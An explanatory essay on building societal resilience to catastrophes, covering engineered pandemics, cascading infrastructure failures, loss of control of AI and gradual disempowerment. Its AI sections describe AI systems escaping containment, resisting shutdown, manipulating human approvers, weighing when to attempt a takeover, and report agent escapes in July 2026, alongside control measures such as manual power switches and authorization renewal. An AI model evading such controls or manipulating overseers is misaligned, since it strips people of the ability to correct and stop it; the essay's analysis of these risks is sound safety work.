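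Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks nobody should be confident that it is false. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum essay *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* points out that critics often overstate his position. He thinks the case for surveillance and global governance is only about as strong as the hypothesis is probable, and he also discusses their dangers. One danger is that global surveillance could be irreversible too, since a government able to watch everyone could stop an opposition from forming. Weighing Bostrom's remedy therefore means comparing the chance of a black ball with the chance of a permanent tyranny.

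In Bostrom's account, better defenses can also end a period of vulnerability if they are affordable and keep attacks from causing unacceptable damage. That may never be possible against nuclear explosions, but it is more plausible against pathogens, which have to spread from person to person.

### Prevention, response and resilience

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Owen Cotton-Barratt, Max Daniel and Anders Sandberg, 2020) divides the path to extinction into three stages. A catastrophe has to start, grow to a global scale, and then kill everyone who is left. Prevention addresses the first stage, response the second, and resilience the third. Most writing on AI uses "resilience" more broadly, to include much of what this paper calls response.

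The chance of extinction is the product of three probabilities:

P(origin) × P(scaling, once it has started) × P(endgame, once it is global)

With values of 10%, 20% and 5%, the total is 0.1%. *Defense in depth*, a summary of the argument, explains that halving the risk at any one layer halves the total. But a reduction of one percentage point lowers the total most at the layer with the lowest risk. Lowering the 10% to 9% cuts the total by a tenth, while lowering the 5% to 4% cuts it by a fifth.

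The layers are not equally valuable if disasters short of extinction also count. In the example, the chance of a global catastrophe is 2%, and one in 20 of those catastrophes kills everyone. Halving the risk of origin or of scaling would cut the chance of a global catastrophe to 1%, while halving the endgame risk would leave it at 2%. A government that wants to protect people alive today should therefore probably spend more on the earlier layers.

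Preparing for lesser disasters may still reduce the risk of extinction. *Extinction of the human species*, a literature review, finds it unclear whether pandemics or nuclear war could plausibly kill everyone. It argues that a civilization that handles such threats well will have more resources, foresight and ability to coordinate when it faces a worse one.

### An engineered pandemic

With an engineered pandemic, time is likely to run out first. A virus that doubled its infections every week and caused no illness for six months would infect about 67 million people before the first patient felt sick. Testing sewage for unfamiliar genetic material could reveal such a virus earlier, but only if the testing were already under way in the right places.

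Societies could also lose the chance to learn from one pandemic before the next. Decades may pass between severe natural pandemics, but an attacker who can make one pathogen might release another before a vaccine for the first is ready. Each pathogen would need its own vaccine and trials, but the same respirators and air filters can work against both if both pathogens are airborne.

Whether society would keep functioning is harder to judge. Europe's kingdoms, towns and church survived the Black Death, which killed perhaps a third to a half of the continent's people in the mid-14th century, far above Bostrom's threshold. But most Europeans then lived close to the fields that fed them, while a modern city depends on truck drivers, power engineers and water technicians whom it can't quickly replace.

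Protecting these workers could benefit many more people than the workers themselves. Suppose a power company needs 60% of its control-room staff to keep the grid running, and a pandemic keeps half of them at home because they are ill, afraid or caring for relatives. The grid would fail. If good respirators halve the absences, 75% of the staff come to work and the grid keeps running, as do the water pumps, refrigerators and vaccine factories that need electricity. An imperfect defense can therefore prevent a total collapse if it keeps an essential service above its minimum staffing level.

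Resilience can thus help a great deal against a pandemic, but mostly if people build it beforehand. No response plan can produce billions of respirators in the weeks available once a fast-spreading virus emerges. Prevention is still essential, because even a society that survives could lose hundreds of millions of people.

### Many infrastructure failures at once

The shipping company Maersk recovered from the NotPetya attack of 2017 partly by luck. The malware wiped the company's domain controllers, the servers that record who may use its network. One in Ghana survived because a power cut had disconnected it before the attack. Staff carried its data to Britain, and the company reinstalled about 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days.

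Maersk could do this because most of the world around it still worked. Airlines flew, suppliers had computers to sell, and the rebuilding center had electricity. If an attack disabled power, telecommunications and transport together, each would need the others in order to recover. Telephone networks need electricity, and engineers restarting a grid need telephones, fuel and passable roads.

Shared help also runs out when many utilities fail at once. Suppose a country has 20 specialist teams that each need five days to restore a utility. One failed utility is back in five days, but if 100 fail together, the last ones wait 25 days. If each utility has a week of backup fuel, 80 of the 100 run out before they are repaired. The teams could reduce the harm by starting with the utilities that others depend on, but officials would have to agree on that order beforehand, while they could still talk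 to one another.

Time is therefore the condition most directly at risk, and society may then stop functioning if food and water stay cut off for weeks. People would usually keep the chance to learn, since infrastructure failures leave most of the population alive at first. Manual controls, local stocks and offline copies of software give people more time, and differences among systems limit how many fail at once.

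*No Place to Hide?* reviews which regions could best withstand global catastrophes, including large cyberattacks, pandemics, nuclear war and several natural disasters, and finds none resilient to all of them. Australia does well across the widest range, but even it would need continued trade and cooperation. The features that help most often are isolation, self-sufficiency (above all in food), good government and decentralization. These features can conflict. A remote island, for example, can close its borders to a virus but may have no other source of fuel or medicine if a cyberattack stops the ships.

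### Losing control of AI systems

Loss of control means AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily restore it. All three conditions could then fail together, because the systems might prevent repairs, act faster than officials can meet, and learn from a failed attempt at least as well as people do.

Toner doubts that adaptation would be enough. She sees the adaptation buffer as a variation on the way humanity has long coped with new technologies that give bad actors powerful tools, but humanity has no experience with machines more capable than people.

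The AI Futures Project accepts that auditing and monitoring can control AI that is close to human ability, which could buy time to find better methods. But it expects ordinary defenses to fail against a far more capable system. It borrows a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, who divides security threats into Mossad (the Israeli intelligence service) and everyone else. In his joke, a good password is enough against everyone else, but nothing works against Mossad. The project concludes that people should avoid creating such an adversary by aligning AI systems, which means making sure that their goals do not conflict with human ones.

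Narayanan and Kapoor reply by distinguishing capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they argue that many limits on AI's power are, and should be, outside the AI system, so that the system cannot remove them by improving its own design. For example, a hospital might let an AI system draft orders for medicine but require a pharmacist to approve them and payment to come from a separate account. However capable the system became, it would still lack the authority to spend the money. Such limits count as resilience because they change society rather than the model.

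The two men think such control is possible without alignment, and not especially hard. The escapes of July 2026 raise doubts about whether it is that easy. OpenAI and Anthropic both meant to keep their agents off the internet, and both failed through ordinary mistakes. But Hugging Face detected and stopped the intruders without OpenAI's help, so a defense outside the developer's control worked, at least against the systems of that time.

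Companies may also remove the limits themselves. The AI Futures Project argues that the boldest users, such as AI laboratories, governments and armed forces, will set how quickly people hand decisions to AI. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors said they used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals to adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which only about 12% of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, and much of the other use was for tasks such as transcribing notes. The two figures measure different things, and neither measures how many doctors accept AI advice without checking it, which is what matters for control.

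Human approval also stops being a limit if an AI system can persuade the pharmacist to approve anything. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The AI Futures Project sees no reason why human ability should be the upper limit, since exceptionally charismatic people are already far more persuasive than average. Experiments can partly settle this dispute, but volunteers in a study have less at stake than an engineer guarding a power station.

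The two sides also disagree about how to treat a danger that may not exist. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk because the true risk could be zero and research might show whether it is. The AI Futures Project answers that people said much the same about COVID-19 in early 2020, when predictions of its global spread still relied on unproven assumptions. Under the earlier formula, if the risk per attempt is equally likely to be zero or 0.2%, the chance of avoiding disaster through 1,000 attempts is 57%, compared with 37% when the risk is known to be 0.1%. The remaining 43% chance of disaster would still justify considerable precautions.

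Narayanan and Kapoor accept in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors. The research agenda Kapoor and colleagues published in November 2026 begins with how to measure progress toward this kind of self-improvement.

Keeping AI systems under control would not remove every catastrophic danger either. Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the fundamental problem is the power that superintelligence would confer, along with lower barriers to creating dangerous technologies. An obedient system could still help its owner design a weapon. Limits on what AI systems may do would also have to apply to the people who direct them.

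### Keeping containment possible

If people lose control of an AI system, their options depend on what they prepared beforehand. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. A response plan is useless once control cannot be regained, so resilience has to keep incidents from reaching that point.

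Gruetzemacher's approach answers part of the Mossad objection. Defenders do not have to outthink a superintelligent system if they rely on physical and mathematical limits that no amount of intelligence can overcome. For example, people could keep manual switches that shut down large energy supplies and that no computer network can override. Autonomous robots could stop working unless a system under human control regularly renewed their authorization. An AI system would then have to use uncertain methods, such as manipulating people, which would give defenders more chances to notice the attempt.

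The difficulty is that defenders would need a complete list of the conditions that keep containment possible, because missing one could make the others ineffective. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that compiling the list would be a large, ongoing task, that no organization is an obvious candidate to run it, and that many measures would do little unless most of the world adopted them. The examples also assume that systems now considered secure would remain secure against a superintelligence.

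The second part of the plan is to survive the containment itself. Stopping a runaway system might mean isolating networks, closing data centers or, in the worst case, cutting power. Each would hurt people who depend on those services, and leaders might hesitate for that reason. Suppose an uncontained incident would cost $10 trillion, and a shutdown that would certainly stop it costs $500 billion. Acting is worthwhile on average once the chance that the threat is real exceeds:

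cost of shutdown ÷ loss avoided

In this example, the shutdown is justified once the estimated chance of catastrophe reaches 5%. If hospitals, food distributors and water companies could get through the shutdown well enough to reduce its cost to $100 billion, that threshold would fall to 1%. If the estimated chance were doubling every day, leaders could then act more than two days earlier. Food reserves and manual controls can therefore let leaders act sooner against an AI system, even though they don't affect the system itself.

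Acting earlier also causes more false alarms. A government that acted whenever the chance of a catastrophe reached 1% might shut things down unnecessarily 99 times out of 100, and the public would soon stop cooperating. Leaders might also abuse the power to order shutdowns. Gruetzemacher proposes that each level of containment begin when the incident's damage roughly equals the damage the containment would do. That would prevent some overreactions, but a rule based on damage already done would be slow to stop an incident that is still growing.

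The right response also depends on whether the AI system is working against people. If several automated systems interact badly, as trading programs sometimes do, automatic circuit breakers can separate them and let operators restart quickly. If an AI system resists efforts to stop it, officials need the authority to order deliberate, increasingly severe steps. In both cases, people have to remove the cause before reconnecting anything. OpenAI failed to do this in July when it rebuilt the server that its agents had crashed.

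Gruetzemacher expects good preparation to deter AI systems from attempting a takeover, because they would be less sure of success. This assumes that a system weighs its chances much as a cautious government would. A system that expected defenses to keep improving might instead have a reason to act early.

Gruetzemacher also calls these measures politically tractable, since they require neither a pause in AI development nor a solution to alignment. Few politicians would oppose larger food reserves, but governments can easily stop paying for them, as California did with its mobile hospitals. Food is still a sensible place to start, because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a global disaster, and the reserves would be useful in many other emergencies.

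### Losing influence without a shock

People could also lose control without any incident. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures have served human interests partly because they needed human participation. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI systems can do most of this work, institutions will have less reason to respond to what people want. These effects can reinforce one another. For example, a government that gets its revenue from a few AI companies depends less on its citizens, and the companies can use their wealth to influence its laws.

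Under gradual disempowerment, none of the usual conditions for recovery obviously fails. Society keeps functioning, there are years in which to respond, and no shock interrupts learning. But no single event makes people act. Gruetzemacher classes gradual disempowerment as accidental loss of control and recommends circuit breakers for accidents, but a circuit breaker needs an event to trigger it. By the time people agreed to switch the systems off, they might no longer know how to live without them. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* page describes a related worry, that long-term trends could bring society into a "state of vulnerability" to loss of control.

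Suppose people make all of an institution's important decisions today, and each year they hand a tenth of those that remain to AI. The share made by people would fall below half in the seventh year and to 12% after 20 years. An official who compared each year only with the one before would see the same modest change every time, and would need to compare it with the starting point to see the overall decline.

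A fixed baseline could therefore provide the missing warning. A government might decide in advance which decisions people must keep, measure who actually makes them, and require a public vote before the human share falls below a set level. A simple count would still include officials who approve every recommendation within seconds, even though they no longer make the decisions themselves. To detect this, inspectors could insert bad recommendations and measure how many each official rejects.

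Institutions can also maintain their ability to work without AI. A benefits office that processes some claims each week without it would preserve the necessary skills and discover what it depends on AI to do. This practice costs money and makes the office slower than rivals that skip it, so competition will tend to eliminate the practice unless the law requires everyone to take part. Institutions may not notice the lost ability until they need it, just as the ranchers in Holling's example had no reason to miss the drought-resistant grasses until the drought came.
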